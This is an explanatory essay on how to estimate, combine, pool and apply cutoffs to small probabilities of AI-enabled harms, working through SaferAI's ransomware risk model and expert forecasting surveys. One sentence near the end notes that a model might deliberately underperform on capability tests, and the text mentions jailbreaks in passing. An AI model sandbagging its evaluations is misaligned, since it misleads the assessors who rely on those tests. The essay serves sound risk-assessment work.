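# Combining small probabilities of future AI-enabled harms, and what to do with those too unreliable to use

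## What is being estimated, and two reasons to set an estimate aside

AI-enabled harm is harm to people or property that an AI system causes or makes easier to cause. Examples include a cyberattack in which the attackers use a model and an epidemic started by someone who learned the laboratory work from a chatbot. Governments, AI companies and research groups try to estimate how likely such harms are because they have to decide which ones to spend money on preventing and whether a given model is safe to release. Many of the worst harms have never happened, so the estimates rest largely on judgement. Many of the estimated probabilities are a fraction of a percent a year, and some are far lower.

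An assessor has to combine these small probabilities, and may decide that some are not worth using. A cutoff is a probability below which the assessor does not use estimates as they stand. Some people set a cutoff because they distrust estimates below it, and others because they think risks below it are too small to matter. Either reason can lead to the same cutoff.

### What an estimate has to specify

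People who work on AI often quote their p(doom), which is the field's best-known estimate but a poor model for the others. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind (extinction, or a permanent loss of control), different dates, and different assumptions about what governments do in the meantime.

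A usable estimate specifies the event, how severe it must be to count, the period in which it must happen, and the conditions the estimator assumes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Both figures include human-caused epidemics in which AI plays no part, so AI's contribution is the increase of 1.2 percentage points rather than the full 1.5%.

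Conditions can also come true sooner than the estimators expect. Most participants thought that AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025. Other conditions lower the estimate. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if there were also protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

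Severity and horizon matter at least as much. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were far lower:

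| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The answer to two of these questions is 1%. One question covers the next few years in a world where AI matches or surpasses the best humans, and the other covers the next quarter-century in a world where AI remains a capable assistant. Per year, the first risk is roughly five times the second. Someone who hears only that experts say 1% cannot tell which question they were answering, or whether they meant 50 deaths or 800 million.

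Words like "catastrophic" can also refer to events of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, in which 272 experts could see each other's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from "dangerous capabilities" within five years at 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the forecasting institute's survey, $100 billion of damage qualified as what the institute called a smaller-scale event. Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

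### From one year to five

If an event has the same probability p in every year, given that it has not happened yet, the chance of getting through five years without it is (1 − p)⁵, so the chance that it happens within five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For small probabilities, this is close to five times the yearly figure. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 1 in 20,000 over five years. Multiplying by five overstates larger risks more. At 1.5% a year, the five-year probability is 7.3% rather than 7.5%, and at 20% a year it is 67% rather than 100%.

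The yearly risk from AI is probably not constant. Even in the slow scenario above, the medians imply that it at least doubles after 2030. When the risk changes from year to year, the assessor has to multiply the chances of avoiding the harm in each year.

Some industries measure risk per unit of exposure instead of per year. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. A large fleet accumulates a billion flight hours much sooner.

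### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability can mean an observed frequency, which is the share of cases in which something happens. This suits insurers and casinos, but it gives odd results for events that happen once or never. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. Frequencies also depend on the group used to calculate them. The share of people who live to 80 differs between men and non-smokers, and a man who does not smoke belongs to both groups. Similarly, an AI-enabled epidemic could be counted among past epidemics, past terrorist attacks or past misuses of new technology, with a different answer each time.

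Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is standardly defined by a betting price. Your degree of belief in an event is 5% if 5 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar when the event happens. If your prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer you a set of bets on which you lose money whatever happens. This is a common argument for making degrees of belief obey the same arithmetic as frequencies, and it is the justification for an assessor to multiply and add opinions.

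The betting definition is awkward for rare disasters because a winner may be unable to use the prize. During the 1999 solar eclipse, for example, someone in Britain bet on the end of the world for a prize of a million pounds. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet. Prices can also be too coarse. If a bet pays one dollar and is priced in whole cents, a 0.3% risk can't be distinguished from an impossible one. A person may also have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single fair one.

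Nearly all estimates of severe AI-enabled harm are degrees of belief. Murray and colleagues say they ask experts because there is little data on actual harm directly tied to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

The evidence behind a probability can be strong or very thin. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) cites an estimate of 1 in 10 million a year for an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. It also cites a study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia that put the yearly probability between 0.001% and 7% with 90% confidence, a 7,000-fold range.

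### Odds, mean, median and expected harm

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. When the probability is small, the odds are almost equal to it.

When several people answer the same question, the mean is the sum of their answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The two can differ widely. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Five invented answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would give the same mean and median. The 65%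 answer contributes four-fifths of that mean, but raising it to 99% would not change the median.

Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the size of its harm. For example, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also lets them design worrying attack plans. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the 12,000 is an average over many years with no such epidemic and rare years with a very deadly one.

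### Where a cutoff can enter

Assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to one harm. They pool several people's estimates of that harm into one figure. Then they combine the probabilities of separate harms into a total risk, the probability that at least one of them occurs. Applying a cutoff at any of these stages can change the result.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.1% and an expert is assessing the risk of an attack on a power grid within five years. The expert estimates a 10% chance that a capable group tries, a 10% chance that it gets past the defences with a model's help, and a 5% chance that the resulting blackout reaches the chosen severity. These invented figures multiply to 0.05%. The product is below the cutoff even though each step is above it, so the assessor has to say whether the cutoff applies to each step or to the product.

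A second expert estimates 0.25%. The mean of the two estimates is 0.15%, which is above the cutoff. If the assessor applies the cutoff before averaging, the first estimate falls below it. The result is then 0.25% if the assessor ignores that estimate, or 0.125% if the assessor counts it as zero.

Now suppose that the assessment covers twenty unrelated harms, each with a probability of 0.05%. Each falls below the cutoff, so a rule that sets such probabilities to zero gives a total of zero. Yet the probability that at least one harm occurs is about 1%, ten times the cutoff. That figure depends on the harms being unrelated. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high probability that at least one will happen, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are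 likely correlated.

### Too unreliable or too small

An assessor sets a reliability cutoff because estimates below it seem too poorly founded to use, and a negligibility cutoff because risks below it seem too small to matter, even if well measured. The risk literature calls a negligibility cutoff a de minimis threshold. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) describes the underlying idea as permission to ignore a sufficiently small risk, or at least to treat it very differently from other risks. The paper rejects this idea, but philosophers still disagree about it.

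The right reliability cutoff depends on the evidence. It might lie below one in a billion where long records support the figures, while a sceptic might set it at 10% for unaided guesses about unprecedented events. A well-measured risk of one in a billion can therefore be reliable enough to use but small enough to neglect, while a guess of 5% can be too unreliable to use but too large to neglect. The figures that Rowe and Beard cite differ in much the same way. The asteroid risk falls below a negligibility cutoff of one in a million a year. The risk of accidental nuclear war exceeds that cutoff even at the bottom of its range, although the range is imprecise. An assessor who applies one reliability cutoff to every kind of risk is treating smallness as a sign of poor evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

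There are good reasons to distrust some of these numbers. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that treating an expert's exact probability as known is a simplification, which holds only for someone fully convinced that the estimate is right. In the survey of AI researchers, a separate group of respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, against 5% for the broader event, even though on a plain reading the first is only part of the second and so cannot be more likely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the survey, also describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare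 events.

Setting aside an unreliable estimate does not imply that the true risk is small. The estimate may be too low as easily as too high, and replacing it with zero is itself a very confident estimate. Rowe and Beard worry that policymakers will see a range as wide as the one for nuclear war and conclude that they can ignore the risk, even though its high upper end is a reason to pay it more attention. Better evidence might make an unreliable estimate usable, but it would not change the case for setting aside a risk that is negligible and already well measured.

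Whether a risk is negligible depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A cutoff based only on probability would treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 people the same as a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, though the expected harm is 0.0001 deaths in the first case and 8,000 in the second.

Published rules often mix the two reasons, as the British government's thresholds for including a risk in its national assessment do. Academic work has also considered them together. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses whether adding a requirement about knowledge could save a rule for ignoring very small probabilities. When a rule gives a number without the reason for it, nobody can tell whether better evidence about an excluded risk should lead to its being included again.

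## Building the probability of one harm from its steps

An assessor can't count past cases of a harm that has never happened, but there may be evidence about the steps that lead to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this kind of evidence in WASH-1400, its 1975 study of reactor accidents. The study drew heavy criticism, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and minor events of this kind led to the Three Mile Island accident the same year. The research organisation SaferAI recounts this history in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary of its attempt to do something similar for AI.

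### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues, who developed the method at SaferAI, divide the work into six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios. There are hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, so the assessors keep a few that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: how many actors attempt it, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
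3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make no real use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick tests of AI ability that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the attackers had a model that could pass those tests up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The expected harm in a year is the product of the four factors:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

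For a rare harm, the assessor may also want the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the assessor can calculate this with the formula for several years, replacing the number of years with the number of attempts.

### Chains and alternative paths

The third factor, the probability of success, usually takes the most work, because an attack consists of several steps that must all succeed. For a chain of k steps,

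P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₂ is the probability that the second step succeeds given that the first one has, and so on for later steps. The formula is exact with these conditional probabilities, even if the steps depend on each other. It can give the wrong answer when an expert instead estimates each step for an average attacker. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The true probability of passing both is 41%, because most of the attackers who reach the second step are skilled.

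If there are K different paths to the same harm, and they are independent, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K)

For example, an attacker might get into a network by phishing (20%) or through a software flaw (30%), and can try both. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. If the attacker then needs a final step with a probability of 50%, the chance of completing the attack is 22%. Treating the two routes as independent paths of 10% and 15% gives 23.5%, which is too high because they share the last step. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly. They also allow for attackers who can try only one option. If these attackers choose phishing half the time, their chance of getting in is 25%, the average of the two.

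### A ransomware attack

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In one, a group of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

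The baseline has about ten such groups worldwide. To get this number, the researchers start with 700 criminal affiliates who use other people's ransomware and assume that 200 of them are groups of the right size. They then multiply by the shares that attack companies of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and break in through a software flaw (29%). They have three rough figures for attempts per group, 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settle on 200, giving most weight to the lowest because it reflects how much work ten people can do.

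Their estimates for the steps, with 90% ranges, are as follows:

| Step | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run the attackers' own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
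| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all of them succeed is only 6.4%. At that rate, ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times a year. If each success costs roughly $0.8 million, counting ransom and recovery, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

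Errors also multiply, so if each of the nine probabilities is a tenth higher than it should be, the product is 2.4 times what it should be. The choice of steps matters too, because each extra step lowers the result. Murray and colleagues try to include only steps whose failure would end the attack, and they leave out anything that another step already covers. For instance, they omit keeping long-term access to the network, which attackers often do but don't need to. Adding that step with a probability of 80% would have cut the product to 5.1%. Some gangs now skip encryption and only threaten to publish what they stole, which removes the last step and raises the probability to 8%.

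### Ranges and random draws

For each factor, SaferAI asks its experts for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, which can be skewed in either direction but stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as money they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If recovery could cost from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, with $0.65 million most likely, the mean would be $0.73 million.

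A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions by repeated random draws. In each draw, the program picks one expert, takes a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. Thousands of draws give a distribution for the final answer. (How to weigh the experts against each other is a question about pooling, which the next section takes up.)

The paper reports 100,000 draws for the ransomware scenario, with language models in place of the experts. One set of draws assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of an AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, which are now well behind the frontier. The other assumes an AI that can do every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the two hacking tests that SaferAI uses as indicators.

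| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, 2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Success per attempt, AI that passes every test | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Expected harm a year, 2025 AI | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn |
| Expected harm a year, AI that passes every test | $30m | $196m | $2.9bn |

The figure of $103 million isn't comparable with the baseline of $102 million, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the other figure is the peak of a simulated distribution. With 2025 AI, for example, the most likely values of the nine steps multiply to about 11%, but the most likely value of the product is 1.6%, because one or two low draws are enough to make the whole product small.

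### Mean, median and a common cause

An invented chain of five steps makes this easier to see. The assessor does not know whether each step has a probability of 10% or 50%, and thinks the two equally likely. If the steps vary independently, there are 32 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 50% | Combinations | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.025% |
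| 3 | 10 | 0.125% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.625% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.125% |

The mean probability across the 32 combinations is 0.243%, the same as the product of the five steps' average probabilities of 30% each. The median is 0.075%, halfway between 0.025% and 0.125%. The probability is below the mean in 26 of the combinations, and the single worst combination contributes 40% of the mean. With a cutoff of 0.1%, an assessor would keep this harm if they reported the mean but set it aside if they reported the median.

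The mean is the right figure for expected harm because it counts rare bad combinations in proportion to how likely they are. The median is useful for describing a typical case.

Now suppose that one unknown raises or lowers the probability of all five steps together, such as whether defenders are good or bad at spotting AI-assisted attacks. Risk analysts call this a common cause. The chance of the whole chain is then either 0.001% or 3.125%, and the mean is 1.56%, more than six times as high as before. An assessor who looked at one step at a time would see no difference between the two cases. With ten attempts a year, the probability of at least one success is about 2.3% if the steps vary independently and 13.6% if they move together.

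A 2022 simulation of existential risk from AI illustrates the gap between mean and median. It used survey answers from 42 people as the possible values for each step in a six-step argument for catastrophe. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the runs, although averages of the same answers put it above 10%. This suggested that we probably live in a low-risk world, but the strength of that conclusion depends on whether the uncertainties about the steps are independent. If some fact about AI makes most of the steps likely or unlikely together, high-risk worlds are more common than the simulation implies. A low median also doesn't reduce the expected harm, which depends on the mean.

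SaferAI's simulation accounts for some of the correlation between uncertainties in different steps. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an expert's pessimism about every step carries through the whole draw. But the simulation samples each value independently within that expert's ranges, so it doesn't account for a single unknown that makes the expert uncertain about every step.

### Human and language-model estimators

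Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a group discussion. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

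For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human ones. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, and the human estimates of how much AI increases the expected harm were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

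Both the human experts and Claude gave some odd answers. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Claude sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it was told in the prompt that this AI could solve all the easier ones too.

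In seven of the nine scenarios, 2025 AI raised the expected harm above the baseline. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude attributed this to AI tools hindering skilled attackers. But the researchers also noticed that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Where the baseline had a long tail of high values, this alone reduced the mean, so some of the apparent fall may have nothing to do with attackers.

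Murray and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert who knew that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three, which is good evidence that a reviewer can catch large errors, such as 25% in place of 90%. Review helps less with small errors. The original estimate for the step of running the attackers' code was 50% and the expert suggested 60%, but there is little data to show which is closer.

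The evidence is limited in similar work too. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which also converts tests of AI ability into risk estimates, warns that all its estimates are highly uncertain because the sample is small and the evidence is fragmentary.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula for alternative paths covers only the paths that someone has listed. Analysts normally add a leak term, the probability that the harm comes about in some other way. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, and say that they do not claim to have included every path. With a leak of L, the formula becomes

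P = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − P₁) × … × (1 − P_K)

A small leak, meaning a small chance that the harm arises in a way not listed, hardly matters if the listed paths are fairly likely, but it can make up almost all of the total if they are very unlikely. Suppose the listed paths come to 0.01% and the leak is 0.5%. The total is 0.51%, and more work on the listed paths will not change it much. I expect leaks to be the largest problem with very low estimates for new kinds of harm.

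The choice of scenarios also leaves out some paths. SaferAI favoured attacks that were common in the past, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They expected such attacks to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following twelve months, which are now almost over.

Fat tails are another source of underestimation. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, extreme attacks contribute much of the mean. SaferAI's experts give ranges for the average damage, not for the damage of individual attacks, and they may not allow enough for the extremes. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $0.8 million each and one costs $1 billion, the mean is $1.8 million. An expert who considered only the ordinary attacks would estimate $0.8 million, less than half the true mean. Murray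 and colleagues recommend modelling the tails separately.

They also treat the main factors as independent, although more criminals will probably attempt an attack that works more often. Say there are two equally likely cases, one with 5 groups and a success rate of 3%, and one with 15 groups and a success rate of 9.8%. The averages are 10 groups and 6.4%, which multiply to 0.64 successes per round of attempts. The true average is 0.81, about a quarter higher. A common cause can also affect all nine scenarios. If the tests understate what AI can do, because the testers failed to get the best out of a model or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate will be too low.

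Other simplifications push the figures up. The cyber scenarios assume that defenders do not improve as AI improves, and that attackers can bypass any safeguards on the models they use. SaferAI has not yet compared its results with real incidents, so it is unknown whether the figures are too high or too low overall.

### Steps or a direct estimate

In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader named Fabien argued that it would be better to ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. If an attack is very profitable, the number of attempts may rise sharply, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total, but multiplying fixed numbers leaves them out.

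Krys, who replied for SaferAI, said that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to use them, because if experts agree about the steps but not the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' choice of model hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts who disagree about a total may just be imagining different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent. Krys also cited a textbook that favours breaking questions down, though the studies behind it date from 1988 to 1996. SaferAI hopes to try both methods and use direct estimates of the total to check those built from steps.

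Fabien's objection is strong against estimates of the size of the risk, but the steps also show where attacks fail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log P = log p₁ + … + log pₖ, so each step has a share of the total difficulty. In the ransomware baseline, running the attackers' code has the largest share, about 25%. A defender can use that information even if the $102 million figure is badly wrong.

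### Likelihood bands

Some assessors avoid precise probabilities altogether. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, place likelihoods in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and combine them with levels of severity in a risk matrix. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, their formula has only three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

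Estimating three terms as bands requires much less of the experts than estimating nine separate attack steps, and a band doesn't suggest more precision than they have. But multiplying bands produces a very wide range. If each of the three terms is between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. To get a single figure, the assessor has to pick a point inside each band. The ordinary midpoint, 5.5%, gives a product of 0.017%, while the geometric midpoint, about 3.2%, gives 0.003%. With a cutoff of 0.01%, the choice of midpoint would decide whether the harm stays in the assessment.

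## Pooling several people's estimates of the same harm

SaferAI's simulation pools expert estimates by using one randomly chosen expert per draw. Over many draws, the experts have equal weight, and the mean result is the ordinary average of the results they would have reached separately. For small probabilities, different pooling methods can give answers that differ by a factor of 30 or more, because people who disagree about a rare harm often disagree about how many zeros follow the decimal point.

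### One panel, four answers

Suppose five people estimate the probability that an AI-enabled attack kills at least 100,000 people in the next ten years. Their (invented) answers are 20%, 5%, 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. An assessor could pool them in four common ways:

- The mean is 5.2%.
- The median is 1%.
- For a trimmed mean, the assessor drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Without the 20% and the 0.0001%, the average is 2.0%.
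- For the geometric mean of odds, the assessor converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives 0.17%.

The odds in this case are 0.25, 0.0526, 0.0101, 0.0001 and 0.000001. Their product is about 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the fifth root of that is 0.00168, or a probability of 0.17%. In general, for n people with odds o₁ to oₙ,

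pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, rather than the odds, would give the five people a pooled probability of 0.16% that the attack happens and 94.5% that it doesn't, which leaves more than 5% unaccounted for. With odds, the two always add up to 100%.

### Arguments for the mean and the geometric mean of odds

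The mean is the right answer if one of the five has the correct probability and you have no idea which one. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether someone without training can grow a virus by following a chatbot's instructions. Those who think it possible answer 20% or 5%, and the rest answer close to zero. If you can't tell who is right, it may well be possible, and the mean gives that possibility its full weight, which makes it the natural choice for calculating expected harm.

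The mean also preserves sums. Suppose one expert gives 1% to an epidemic that starts with an accident and 9% to one that starts with an attack, while another gives 9% and 1%. If an epidemic can start in only one of these ways, both experts put the total at 10%. The mean is 5% for each cause, which also totals 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.06% for each cause, which totals only about 6.1%.

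However, a single high answer can determine most of the mean. In a panel of 100, one answer of 10% brings the mean up to a cutoff of 0.1% even if the other 99 people answer zero. Low answers have almost no effect. If the fourth person in the example lowered their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, the mean would still be 5.2%.

The geometric mean of odds suits a different kind of disagreement, in which all five people have roughly the same picture of the risk but each makes an error when turning it into a number. If each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors cancel out when you average the logarithms of the odds, but not in the ordinary mean, where an answer ten times too high distorts the result far more than one ten times too low.

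This rule also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the five people hear about a failed attack and agree that such news is twice as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds double. The pooled odds therefore double too, which raises the pooled probability from 0.17% to 0.33%. With the mean, the order matters. Updating before pooling gives 9.0%, while updating afterward gives 9.9%.

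The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the lowest answers, though. If the most sceptical person says one in a billion instead of one in a million, the pooled figure drops from 0.17% to 0.04%, which is below a cutoff of 0.1%. Hardly anyone has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion for an unprecedented attack. And if anyone answers zero, the pooled figure is zero regardless of the other answers.

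The choice depends on why people disagree. If they have different theories of how the harm could happen, the case for the mean is strong. If they share a theory but quantify it differently, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. Real panels usually have both kinds of disagreement, and I know of no rule that can tell them apart using only the estimates.

### Arguments for the median and the trimmed mean

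The median needs less theory to justify it. One person can't move it far by misreading the question, mistyping a number or exaggerating to influence the result. With an odd number of people, it also comes out the same whether they answer in percentages, odds or logarithms. Using the median assumes that the middle estimate is a sensible one and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are. Ignoring that distance is a serious drawback if the people with high estimates know something the others don't.

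A trimmed mean is a compromise for assessors who think the extreme answers are probably mistakes but want to use the values of the rest. Trimming usually lowers the result when probabilities are small, even though it removes as many low answers as high ones, because the high answers make up most of the sum. In the example, dropping the 20% answer removes more than three-quarters of the total, while dropping the 0.0001% answer removes almost nothing.

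All four rules can fail when people have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start from odds of 1 to 1,000. Each learns a different fact that multiplies the odds by ten, so each now estimates about 1%, and every rule above combines their estimates into about 1%. Someone who knew both facts, and had reason to think them independent, would multiply the odds by 100 and reach about 9%.

Some forecasters try to correct for this by extremising, which means moving the pooled figure further from 50%. Here that would push the 1% towards zero, although the combined evidence supports a higher figure. The correction has to start from what the forecasters believed before they saw their evidence, instead of from 50%, but assessors seldom ask them for that earlier estimate.

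### Applying a cutoff before pooling

Now suppose the assessor has a cutoff of 0.1%. The answers of 0.01% and 0.0001% fall below it. The assessor could set them to zero, raise them to 0.1% or delete them:

| Pooling rule | As given | Set to zero | Raised to 0.1% | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
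| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Setting the low answers to zero changes the mean by only 0.002 percentage points, but it reduces the geometric mean of odds to zero, even though three of the five people think the risk is at least 1%. Raising the low answers to 0.1% multiplies the geometric mean of odds by six. The increase depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01%, raising the lowest answer to that level would bring the geometric mean of odds to 0.42%.

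Deleting the two answers raises the result under every rule, because the assessor is removing only sceptics. It also discards information, though it may seem the most cautious way to treat numbers that nobody trusts. The person who said 0.0001% probably has a well-founded belief that the risk is low, even if the exact number means little. The 20% may rest on equally thin evidence, but the assessor keeps it because it is large.

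If the assessor pools the estimates first and then applies the cutoff, the cutoff changes nothing in this example because all four pooled figures are above 0.1%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Real panels can disagree even more than these five people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They estimated the chances of global disasters, answered dozens of shorter-range questions and tried to persuade each other.

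Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the organisers therefore tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They wanted to see whether these abilities are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting.

For disasters from any cause by 2100, the median specialist gave 20% to a catastrophe and 6% to human extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were:

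| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. But in percentage points, the gap is widest for 2100. It would be misleading to say the groups agree more about one date than another without specifying whether the comparison uses ratios or percentage points.

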